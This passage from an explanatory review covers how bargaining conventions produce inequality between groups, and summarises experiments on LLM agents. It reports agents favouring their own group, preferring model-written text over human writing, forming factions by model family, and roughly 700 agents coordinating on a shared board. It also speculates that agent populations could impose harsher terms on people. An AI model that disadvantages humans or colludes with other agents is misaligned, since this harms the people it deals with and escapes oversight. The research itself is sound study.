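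Bose also ran a version of Tajfel's experiment, in which the model often refused to divide points between groups. Naming the study in the prompt raised refusals from 14 to 24 percent with the original groups, named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky, but lowered them from 19 to 10 percent with invented groups assigned by a coin flip. Adding a one-sentence personality description brought refusals below 5 percent in every condition. When the model did divide the points, it showed modest favoritism if the prompt named the study, but the scores are hard to compare because the share of missing answers differed between conditions.

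Chen answers the leakage objection with the reversed script, because an agent that merely repeated Tajfel's result would favor its own group regardless of what it had seen that group do. This is a good answer to the objection that the agents were repeating that one result, but a weaker one to the possibility that they recognized a test of conformity or reciprocity, since their training data also describe those experiments.

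Prompt wording can also affect the results. Chen tried four versions of the instructions, and a plain-prose version eliminated the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, reducing it from 3.77 to −0.10. In the nine stronger models that showed the effect, it stayed above 2 points with every wording. The label effect was small with every wording when giving was costly. When giving was free, replacing "group" with "team" raised the label effect to its maximum of 10 in two models, perhaps because "team" suggests that members should help each other.

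### Giving points is not bargaining

Under a discriminatory convention, one group demands more and the other yields. Agents in these experiments made no demands on each other, and favoritism on both sides need not leave either group worse off. For example, if four greens and four yellows each give eight points to a member of their own group and two to a member of the other, every agent receives ten points per round on average, the same as if everyone shared equally.

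Group size also works differently than in the bargaining models, where a small minority more often ends up with less. If there were three greens and nine yellows, and each agent still divided its points between one member of each group, greens would receive 14 points on average and yellows about 8.7. The minority would gain because nine yellows would each have to give something to one of only three greens.

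Chen also gave groups unequal starting wealth and showed it to the agents. Over ten rounds, the poorest group gained more than the richest on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, largely because rich agents favored their own group less than poor agents did. The opposite happens in the bargaining models where a larger share now improves a group's position later.

Copying could sustain an unequal pattern. If greens and yellows had all seen both groups favor greens, agents that copy what they have seen might continue to favor greens. With the same eight-to-two splits, greens would average 16 points per round and yellows 4. Chen tested agents' reactions to such histories one at a time, but did not let a whole society continue playing from them.

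Even then, payoffs would not sustain the pattern as they do in the 30-50-70 game, where a yellow player who refuses the smaller share earns less. An agent that divides points among others can stop favoring greens without reducing its own payoff in that round, and if it is allowed to keep points, it earns the most by giving none away.

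## AI agents that tell humans, other models and copies apart

Labels such as Kappa and Tilon meant nothing outside the experiments that used them. But some labels do mean something to an AI agent, such as those that identify its partner as a person, an agent that runs on another company's model, or a copy of itself. Agents respond to all three distinctions, though they don't always favor their own kind.

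### When the partner is human

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini divide points between two recipients by picking one of 13 options. In one version, the middle option gave both recipients 12 points, and each step toward the first option moved one point from the second recipient to the first.

When both groups were agents, an agent gave on average about 15 points to a member of its own group and 9 to a member of the other. When the prompt described the other group as human, the average was close to 12 points each. Favoritism returned when the researchers made the agents doubt that the humans were real, and in the strongest case the split was about 16 to 8. Two other versions, in which favoring one recipient took more or fewer points from the other, showed the same pattern.

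Wang and colleagues warn that agents may come to treat humans as an outgroup. Their results better support the narrower claim that agents favored their own group over recipients they took to be artificial, but gave equal treatment to those they took to be human. The risk is then that an agent mistakes a person for a program. No people took part in the experiment, so the agents that doubted the recipients were human were correct. The prompts also cast every agent as a boarding-school student, so it is unclear whether the agents saw themselves as AI.

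Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured influence instead of generosity. They gave 12 open models questions from nine tasks, ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to logic puzzles. With each question, a model saw seven answers from other participants, all giving the same wrong answer. The table shows how often models dropped their own answer for the wrong one:

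| Distinction | Wrong answer from own side | Wrong answer from other side |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants or humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Own color or other color | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The rate was 13.3 percent when participants had no labels. The models followed AI participants significantly more often than unlabeled ones, but did not follow human ones significantly less often. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to defer to people, or that the models may already assume unlabeled participants in a study are human. If they do assume this, comparing human with unlabeled participants can't show whether the models follow humans less, and only the gap of 5.6 percentage points between AI and human participants is informative. That gap is less than half the gap between two meaningless colors.

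Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering. The rate for unlabeled participants fell to 6.7 percent, and a unanimous group's identity made a significant difference only for the colors. Soffer and colleagues point out that operators may still skip this step to save money.

Models can also disadvantage people when no label identifies them as human. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. The final experiment used five models both as writers and as judges. According to Żatuchin's re-analysis in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time. Human judges chose them only 36 percent of the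 time, so GPT-4's descriptions were not simply better by human standards.

People could lose sales or jobs if the AI agents doing the choosing prefer text written by models. Removing names wouldn't help, because the agents respond to the text itself. But unlike yellows, who can't become greens, people can have a model write for them.

### When the partner is another model

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied two games played by groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other, they repeatedly had to agree on an agent to remove. In every round, each agent voted and sent its vote and a short message to two other agents it chose. The group succeeded or failed together, and no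 agent gained by winning the election or lost by being removed.

The researchers recorded which agents went along with each other's votes and used an algorithm to sort the agents into communities. They then measured how closely these communities matched the model families, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match:

| Family names the agents saw | Communities compared with | Leader election | Removal game |
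|---|---|---|---|
| None | true families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True | true families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled | names shown | **0.18–0.35** | **0.55–0.69** |
| Shuffled | true families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

The shuffled names serve as a control. When agents see true names, those from one family might stick together because of the name or because they write and reason alike. With shuffled names, a Gemma agent might be told that it is a Qwen agent, and all the other agents have false names too. The factions still followed the names, whereas they would have followed the true families if similar writing and reasoning had caused them.

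The match with the true families was highest in groups of nine agents split into families of four, three and two. Giving every agent in such a group a false name means giving all members of at least one family the same name, so grouping agents by name partly matches grouping them by family. Factions also formed when the researchers replaced the family names with colors.

Family names lowered the groups' success rate across the cooperative tasks from 96 to 81 percent, and the groups needed about 30 percent more rounds and 55 percent more text to reach a decision. In the removal game, the names lowered the success rate by 11 percent in groups of nine and by 39 percent in groups of twelve. But the agents had nothing to divide, so no faction could end up with a larger share.

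Agents don't seem to recognize and favor writing by related models. In Żatuchin's re-analysis, the judges chose their own model's text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their shared taste would predict, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.14). The analysis would very likely have detected a five-point preference, but could have missed one of three points or less. Withholding the names of model families should therefore prevent most of this factionalism.

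### When the partner is a copy

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested how models treat themselves in a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60 percent, and the players split it equally. Each point contributed returned only 0.8 points to the player who gave it, but the players' combined total was highest when both contributed everything. The prompt described the opponent either as another AI agent or, by name, as the model itself.

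In the first two of three experiments, the opponent was really a different model. In the third, four real copies played together. The table shows how contributions changed when the prompt used the model's own name:

| Model | Different model, common good | Different model, own payoff | Real copies, common good | Real copies, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | no clear change | no clear change |
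| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | more | no clear change |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | more | **less** |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | more at first | more |

"Common good" and "own payoff" are the goals the prompts gave all players. The numbers are average points per round in the first experiment. In that experiment, the name made models less generous when they were told to pursue the common good and more generous when they were told to pursue their own payoff. Long and Teplica suggest that models with the common-good goal may have been guarding against betrayal by an equally capable opponent.

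In the second experiment, the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped reminding the models whom they were playing. The changes for the same pairs of goals shrank to between −0.6 and +0.5 points, and the paper's text and table give opposite directions for some of them. When models played real copies of themselves, the name mostly increased contributions, except for Llama 4 with the selfish goal. A model's own name evidently affects its contributions, but the effect varies too much between models and prompts to count as loyalty to copies.

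An agent also can't tell from its partner's name how similarly the partner will behave. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score from 0 to 100 percent before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player then gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

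The calculation can change if the players tend to make the same choice. Suppose the other player chooses the same action with probability $b$ and otherwise defects. Cooperating then yields $3b$ on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating looks better when $b$ is above 1/3. If we instead assume that the other player does the opposite whenever it doesn't match, defecting yields $b + 5(1-b)$ on average, and the threshold rises to 5/7. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, and the first was more common. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of reasoning is sound, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

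Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With one, the models differed widely:

- **Cooperated more as the score rose.** Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0 percent. They reached full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80 percent.
- **Never cooperated.** GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent.
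- **Rose and fell.** Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but never at 100 percent.
- **Changed little.** GPT-4o mixed both actions at every score and cooperated only slightly more often at high ones.

Each figure comes from only ten decisions. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise.

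The same reasoning would lead exact copies to share equally in the 30-50-70 game. If two copies always make the same demand, each gets 30 by demanding 30, 50 by demanding 50 and nothing by demanding 70. The argument doesn't apply when a copy plays a person or an unrelated model, so copies could share equally with each other and still follow an unequal convention with everyone else.

### From different treatment to a convention

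Discriminatory conventions rest on expectations, not favoritism, so experiments in which agents hand out points can't show whether agents would follow such a convention. Agents that treat humans fairly when handing out points could still learn to demand more from them when bargaining.

The bargaining models require four things, and researchers have shown each of them only in part or in separate experiments:

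| Requirement | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|
| A visible tag | Shown for "human", model families and a model's own name |
| Separate expectations for each tag | Partly shown: agents treat the tags differently, but that doesn't reveal what demands they expect |
| Demands that must fit together | Shown in trading and price bargaining, but not between these tagged groups |
| Time to settle | Shown for names and descriptions, but not for shares |

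The best evidence for separate expectations comes from the experiments with arbitrary labels, in which agents applied what they had seen of a group to strangers from that group. People also treat AI partners differently in some settings. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games against GPT-5.2 or another person. When players could chat before every round, an estimated 40 percent of those facing a person followed tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move. Almost nobody did so against the AI. Instead, an estimated 40 percent cooperated whatever the AI did, compared with 15 percent against a person. These estimates are uncertain because most games stayed cooperative, so there was little evidence of how players would have reacted to a betrayal.

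In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), by contrast, people contributed about the same to a group project whether one member was labeled "human" or "AI". They saw only anonymous group results, so they couldn't learn how the member labeled AI behaved. People may need feedback on each type of partner before they treat the types differently, such as the separate results for reds and blues that players saw in the Sydney experiment.

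In Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, groups of three traded colored chips that each player valued differently. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved similar total gains (59 and 62 percent of the possible maximum in one version). But no group mixed people and agents, so neither could gain at the other's expense. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) comes closer to an unequal convention, since training language models together as buyers and sellers led to outcomes that favored sellers. That inequality depends on an agent's role, which can change from buyer to seller between deals.

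Mixed groups of people and agents have formed conventions about wording. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had pairs describe ambiguous shapes to each other over 50 turns. Pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 percent correct, and pairs of GPT-5 agents from 56 to 99 percent. Mixed pairs improved only from 54 to about 70 percent. If bargaining works similarly, mixed populations may take longer to settle on any division, equal or unequal.

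A limited search found no experiment in which people and AI agents, or agents from two model families, settled on a lasting unequal split. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, concludes that experiments with AI agents alone can suggest what happens in mixed populations but can't establish it. A direct test would have people and agents play the 30-50-70 game for many rounds with the "human" and "AI" labels true, shuffled or hidden. If the side labeled "AI" gained an advantage even when the labels were shuffled, the label itself would be the cause.

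### An inference about who would get more

Without such an experiment, any prediction about people and AI agents is an inference from the bargaining models. Four considerations matter most, and each could favor either people or AI agents.

In the Red King models, the side that learns faster usually ends up with less if the low demand is fairly good, and with more if it is poor. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of 24 spent 40 rounds developing a shared description of a shape. When agents made up a third of the group, people adapted more than agents did, moving further toward the agents' initial descriptions than agents moved toward the people's.

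In the mixed group, agents changed their wording less than people did in the early rounds, even though they had more opportunity to adapt. Agents were paired with people about 70 percent of the time, while people were paired with agents about 35 percent of the time. However, players lost nothing by adopting another player's description, and people may be less willing to adapt when money is at stake.

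An agent with fixed instructions and no memory of earlier deals doesn't adapt. People then do best by adjusting to whatever it demands, so its operator decides in advance how each deal is split. But an operator who combines the records of thousands of deals and updates the agents every day could learn faster than any one person.

The first demands matter too, and current evidence suggests that people have an advantage there. The language models in the chip-trading game made concessions that other models usually accepted, and GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in at least nine of ten games. People who meet such agents could learn to ask for more. This advantage may not last, because operators can train their agents to bargain harder.

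If AI agents make up 10 percent of bargainers and meetings are random, each agent deals with people nine times as often as each person deals with agents. This gives agents more chances to learn, which would tend to put them at a disadvantage in a mildly unequal game. If agents came to make up 90 percent of bargainers, people would have nine times as much contact instead, but a convention that had formed early could persist.

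A disadvantaged group can end a convention if enough of its members refuse together. People find this hard to organize, but an operator can make every copy of an AI agent refuse on the same day. Agents might also organize themselves. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident in which roughly 700 of about 1,200 independently launched agents coordinated on a shared message board.

The same power could impose a harsher demand on people overnight, or end an unequal convention just as quickly if the operator or a regulator objected. But copies with different operators, prompts and histories may not all change their behavior together. Even among populations of copies of one model, the size of the committed minority needed to change a naming convention varied widely.

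A company whose agent negotiates with thousands of customers loses little when one deal fails, while the customer may lose a home or a job. The company can therefore hold out for more, as the side with the better outside option does in the models. If the customer also has an agent, the customer still loses just as much when a deal fails. An agent whose operator rewards it for closing deals will give in easily, even if the operator could wait.

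Whatever an AI agent wins goes to the person or company it works for. A convention that gave agents 70 and people 30 would mostly favor those who have a capable agent over those who negotiate for themselves. People could escape it by sending their own agent, provided they can afford one that bargains as well. If both sides used agents, "human" would no longer serve as a tag in the negotiation, but the model's name still could.

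## Do these models explain real inequality?

Economists and philosophers built the bargaining models to explain inequality between groups of people, and predictions about AI agents draw on them. Most critics accept the mathematics but doubt that the processes in the models produced the inequalities that actually exist.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What differs between the groups | What produces the inequality | Is the losing side worse off than with no shared rule? | Evidence from people or AI agents |
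|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes from tags | only the tag | early chance, then best replies | no | no direct test with people |
| Hawk–dove | only the tag | early chance, then best replies | **yes**, in theory | conventions in 15 of 16 Sydney sessions that began with this game |
| Minority size | tag and group size | the smaller group learns faster | no | one small study, borderline result |
| Power | tag and outside option | the stronger group loses less by holding out | no | people with more power demand more, but by less than theory predicts |
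| Household tasks | gender | gender settles who learns which task | no, it gains | student experiments, with mixed later results |
| Two identities | size or outside option, on two traits | two disadvantages combine | no | none |
| Scientific credit | tag, often group size | unfair terms, then withdrawal | no | credit gaps that also have other explanations |
| AI agents with labels | only the label | copying or repaying past treatment | not if favoritism is mutual | favoritism in handing out points, possibly learned from published experiments |
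| AI agents and humans | kind of partner | unknown | unknown | no test of lasting unequal splits |

"No shared rule" here means a fractious state. Compared with equal sharing, the losing side in a demand game is always worse off.

The models differ on whether being small hurts a group. In the Red King models, the smaller group usually gets the smaller share when the split is only mildly unequal. In the model of Hwang and colleagues, where people defy conventions on purpose, a large lower class has more trouble ending an unequal convention than a small one. Both results can hold, because the Red King models describe which convention forms first, while the model of Hwang and colleagues describes which one lasts. If both do hold, a group's size alone doesn't predict its share.

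The models also differ in how often they produce inequality. Discriminatory conventions were rare in later versions of the class model, which Weisbuch reads as a model of persistence, but Cochran and O'Connor found inequity in more than half of their imitation runs. In *Dynamics of Inequity*, O'Connor (2025) says that inequity is the more likely outcome. That is true of the game in which people divide both work and rewards, but most of Bruner's simulations with equal groups ended in equal sharing.

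### Possible, minimal and actual explanations

A how-possibly explanation shows only that a process could produce an outcome. In their review of *The Origins of Unfairness*, Watkins and Smead point out that O'Connor sometimes offers this kind of explanation and sometimes makes stronger claims. A "how-potentially" explanation adds that the process is plausible in the real world, and a "how-minimally" explanation adds that the outcome requires very few conditions. Explaining why women earn less than men in a particular country would also require evidence that the process took place there.

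In *Using math to understand inequity* (Oxford University Press, 2020), O'Connor writes that models can reveal possibilities worth testing but can't establish whether the effects actually occur. She gives the minority effect as an example, since nobody had a reason to test for it before the models suggested it.

Some arguments only need the models to show how inequality could arise. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a distribution of wealth is just if it came about through just acquisitions and transfers. In the models, people make demands freely and nobody forces them to accept a deal, yet one group can end up with less for no good reason. O'Connor uses this against Nozick's view, though a follower of Nozick could still insist that the result is just.

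The how-minimally claim is that inequity can arise when people recognize social categories, treat others differently according to category, and learn to do what benefits themselves. O'Connor (2017) argues in *Modeling Minimal Conditions for Inequity* that such a model is useful even if these conditions didn't cause the inequality we see. If these conditions are enough to produce inequity, it could persist or return after reformers remove its present causes, such as prejudice.

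Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation support a similar argument, because they show how individual choices can produce segregation that nobody wants. *Segregation That No One Seeks* reports that segregation tends to occur even when people prefer to be in the minority, as long as they care about who lives in the wider community. *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Even if that is true, the model gives a reason to doubt that repealing discriminatory housing laws would be enough to integrate cities.

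However, conditions that suffice in a model may not suffice in a society where other forces oppose them. As O'Connor acknowledges, people who play the demand game in laboratories almost always ask for equal shares, even when they could gain by asking for more. A good test of the three conditions would give people visible tags and let them ask for half.

### Conquest, slavery and law

Many real hierarchies began with force. Hicks (2019) objects in *White Supremacy and Evolutionary Games* that the minority models get the history of slavery backward. White people were a minority in South Carolina from about 1708 to 1910. In 1788, the colony that became Haiti had about 25,000 Europeans, 22,000 free people of color and 700,000 enslaved people. If people had met at random, each European would have dealt with enslaved people 28 times as often as each enslaved person dealt with Europeans. Under these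 models, the Europeans should usually have ended up with less in a mildly unequal game.

Hicks suggests that a model could fit if the smaller group also had much more power. The two-demand equations indicate how much it would need. Suppose a very small group bargains with a large one, and each person can ask for 6 or 4 out of 10. The small group settles before the large one reacts, so it gets 6 whenever asking for 6 is its best reply to the large group's first demands. That is true from a third of starting points if the small group has no outside option, half if its outside option is 2, and two-thirds if it is 3. If its outside option is 4 or more, it always gets 6. In such a model, the small group wins because of its power, despite its size. Watkins and Smead make the same point about apartheid, and they consider power and precedent the more plausible explanations in most real cases.

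Slavery also differs from bargaining because enslaved people couldn't walk away. *On the Stability of Racial Capitalism* (Kofi Bright, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) replies that even enslaved people can withhold labor, and cites W. E. B. Du Bois's history of how they did. That history shows that enslaved people had some influence on the terms of their work, but not that those terms arose from bargaining. O'Connor concedes that models in which people interact freely don't capture colonial oppression. She adds that the "racial contract" described by the philosopher Charles Mills is an agreement among white people that excludes everyone else, whereas the models represent a contract between groups.

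The philosopher Ann Cudd, in another review of *The Origins of Unfairness*, considers whether the models are too "bloodless" and seem to relieve oppressors of responsibility. She replies first that violence and greed reinforce the models' explanations without refuting them. This assumes that the convention would have formed without violence, which is the point in dispute. She also replies, more convincingly, that historians can use the models to find the moments when privileged people could have acted differently but chose to exploit an unfair convention.

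Durlauf, McMillon and Page (2025) distinguish "bottom-up systemic" causes of inequality from "top-down structural" ones, and argue that complexity theory can help tell them apart. The bargaining models describe bottom-up causes, while conquest and law are top-down. A top-down cause can also lead to a bottom-up one. If a law forces yellows to accept 30, everyone comes to expect 30, and those expectations can outlast the law. A gap that closes soon after repeal probably depended on the law, while one that remains may depend on a convention or on wealth that one group accumulated under the law. Comparing places where the groups had similar wealth at the time of repeal would help separate the effect of the convention from the effect of wealth.

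### Categories, payoffs and prejudice

One objection is that the models take social categories as given. This is a problem mainly if they are meant to explain where gender or race comes from. Saunders has since modeled how learning from one's own gender could evolve together with gendered behavior.

Watkins and Smead also object that the Red King effect isn't a minimal explanation, because it depends on payoffs and learning rules as well as group size. They ask for evidence that the games in the models resemble real interactions. The objection is strong against explanations of why a particular minority gets less, but weaker against the general claim that unequal conventions can last, because those conventions are stable under many payoffs and several learning rules.

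Prejudice is also missing from most of the models, although O'Connor accepts that much real discrimination involves it. Prejudice could cause unequal conventions. If greens dislike yellows, they may open with higher demands, which can grow into a convention. Prejudice could also result from these conventions, since people who benefit from a convention have a motive to believe they deserve the benefit. Kofi Bright and colleagues expect such people to develop justifications for the social order. An experiment could measure attitudes toward a new, meaningless category before and after a convention forms. If greens came to look down on yellows only afterward, the convention would be the likely cause.

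### Race and capitalism

Kofi Bright and colleagues try to connect the models to a particular history. They defend a claim from the theory of racial capitalism, which holds that racial hierarchy helps capitalism survive. The theory is contested, and Monthly Review's *Histories of Racial Capitalism and the Dynamics of the Capitalist System* (2022) describes mounting criticism of the term.

Kofi Bright and colleagues offer a functional explanation, which explains why something exists or spreads by what it does for a larger system. Critics of such explanations often object that being useful doesn't bring a thing into existence. Kofi Bright and colleagues respond with a mechanism in which powerful people learn to pay attention to whichever categories benefit them most. They argue that race serves this purpose well because it is hard to change, easy to recognize and inherited.

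In one set of simulations, agents demand 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of a resource, and one group may have a better outside option. Every agent meets every other in each round, and may then copy a more successful member of its own group. Discrimination often emerged when agents couldn't change the tags that mark their group. It became much rarer when each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of switching to a random tag and strategy.

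In another version, agents had a small chance (1 percent in the reported runs) of copying someone from the other group, including their tag. Discrimination between tags then disappeared, because either the groups treated each other fairly or everyone ended up with the same tag. The weaker group's freedom to change tags matters most. In an earlier model by Mihaela Popa and colleagues, a weaker group that could change its tag blended in with the stronger one. When only the stronger group could change, it often adopted a distinctive tag and discriminated.

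Powerful agents also learned to rely on accurate tags, because misreading tags lowers their payoffs. In the 30-50-70 game, a green who mistakes a quarter of yellows for greens asks those yellows for 50 instead of 70, and so averages 65 per bargain with yellows rather than 70.

Kofi Bright and colleagues reinterpret copying as one generation replacing the next, with children taking their parents' tags. They don't model inheritance separately.

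Some historical evidence fits this account. Colonial sumptuary laws barred racially dominated groups from wearing certain clothes and jewelry, which kept racial markers reliable. The American "one-drop rule" classified anyone with Black ancestry as Black, which kept many children of slave owners from inheriting their fathers' property or status. Mills argued that race replaced religion as the mark of an outsider partly because people could escape a religious category by converting.

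These laws also show a limit of the models, because legislators deliberately made race harder to change, whereas the simulated agents only learn which existing tag to use. The simulations contain no firms, wages or capital, so they would apply equally well to a hereditary caste system. The models help explain why a hierarchy would rely on race rather than on dress or religion, but not why capitalism in particular would need race.

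Reformers can draw a testable warning from the argument. Kofi Bright and colleagues imagine a society that sorts children by a test they can never retake, shows employers the results, and lets successful parents buy access to better schools. Test scores would then be as fixed, visible and heritable as race, and could support the same kind of inequality.

### Telling a convention from prejudice or inference

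The models compete with the two standard economic explanations, taste-based and statistical discrimination. Onuchic notes that economic theories say little about which groups people discriminate against. The theories do differ in what should happen when circumstances change. In the table, greens are the employers unless it says otherwise:

| Observation | Taste-based | Statistical | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
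| Everyone's productivity becomes known | gap remains | **gap closes** | gap remains |
| A yellow employer hires a yellow worker | equal treatment, if yellows don't share the dislike | **worker still gets a lower estimate** | equal shares |
| Yellows visibly insist on half | some greens avoid them | greens avoid those they expect to be less productive | **greens accept** |
| Yellows are a smaller minority | smaller gap | no simple prediction | **yellows lose more often**, if the split is mild |

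The first row assumes that the groups are equally productive. The second row is useful because a yellow employer with the same information as a green one would draw the same conclusions, whereas under a convention the low share applies only when yellows deal with greens.

Becker's model of taste-based discrimination predicts that Black workers' wages fall further when they are a larger group. The least prejudiced employers hire the Black workers, and a larger group also has to find jobs with more prejudiced employers. The Red King models predict the opposite pattern for mild splits, but it could be hard to detect. With demands of 6 and 4, a minority of 20 percent raises the majority's chance of winning only from 50 to 57 percent, so researchers would need about 400 places to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a tiny minority, about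 70 places would be enough. The places would also have to have formed their conventions independently, and neighboring places probably didn't.

Competition separates the theories less well than it first appears to, because Kenneth Arrow's objection to Becker also applies to conventions. Arrow argued that unprejudiced employers would earn more and eventually take over the market. Similarly, an employer who gave yellows 40 instead of 30 could attract workers from every employer who paid 30, and would still keep 60. An unequal convention can therefore last only if something stops yellows from moving to employers who pay more.

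Onuchic describes a 1995 model in which some employers won't hire Black workers, so Black workers expect a longer job search and accept lower wages. Even unprejudiced employers then offer them less. This resembles a convention because employers take advantage of low expectations, but the expectations come from other employers' prejudice.

Another rival explanation is that people enforce a norm within their own group. In a model by Marcin Pęski and Balázs Szentes, people refuse profitable partnerships with outsiders because their own group would shun them afterward. Keeping deals secret should weaken such a norm but make little difference to a bargaining convention, which depends only on what the two parties expect of each other.

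Existing pay data can't distinguish between the three theories. According to LaCroix and O'Connor (2021), women earn 87 cents for every dollar men earn after adjusting for hours, and a gap remains between women and men with the same education or the same job. Kofi Bright and colleagues cite a similar finding for Black workers in the United States after controls for education, experience and region. All three theories are compatible with these gaps because employers may know more or less about workers than researchers do. Controlling for occupation can also hide part of a convention's effect if the convention steers women into lower-paying jobs.

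The gender gap tends to grow over a career, but this is only weak evidence against statistical discrimination, which may not fade as employers get to know their workers. Onuchic describes a model in which early discrimination corrects itself if employers learn mainly from successes, but can grow if they learn mainly from failures.

Experiments that measure beliefs are more informative, and so far they provide little support for explanations based on conventions. The experiment by Sarsons and colleagues pointed to stereotypes about ability, and in the one by Adriani and colleagues, players' expectations didn't explain the gender differences. Pay records don't show what people asked for or what they thought the other side would accept. Researchers could collect both in real salary negotiations and check whether employers who expect women to accept less actually offer them less, even when they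 rate women and men as equally productive.
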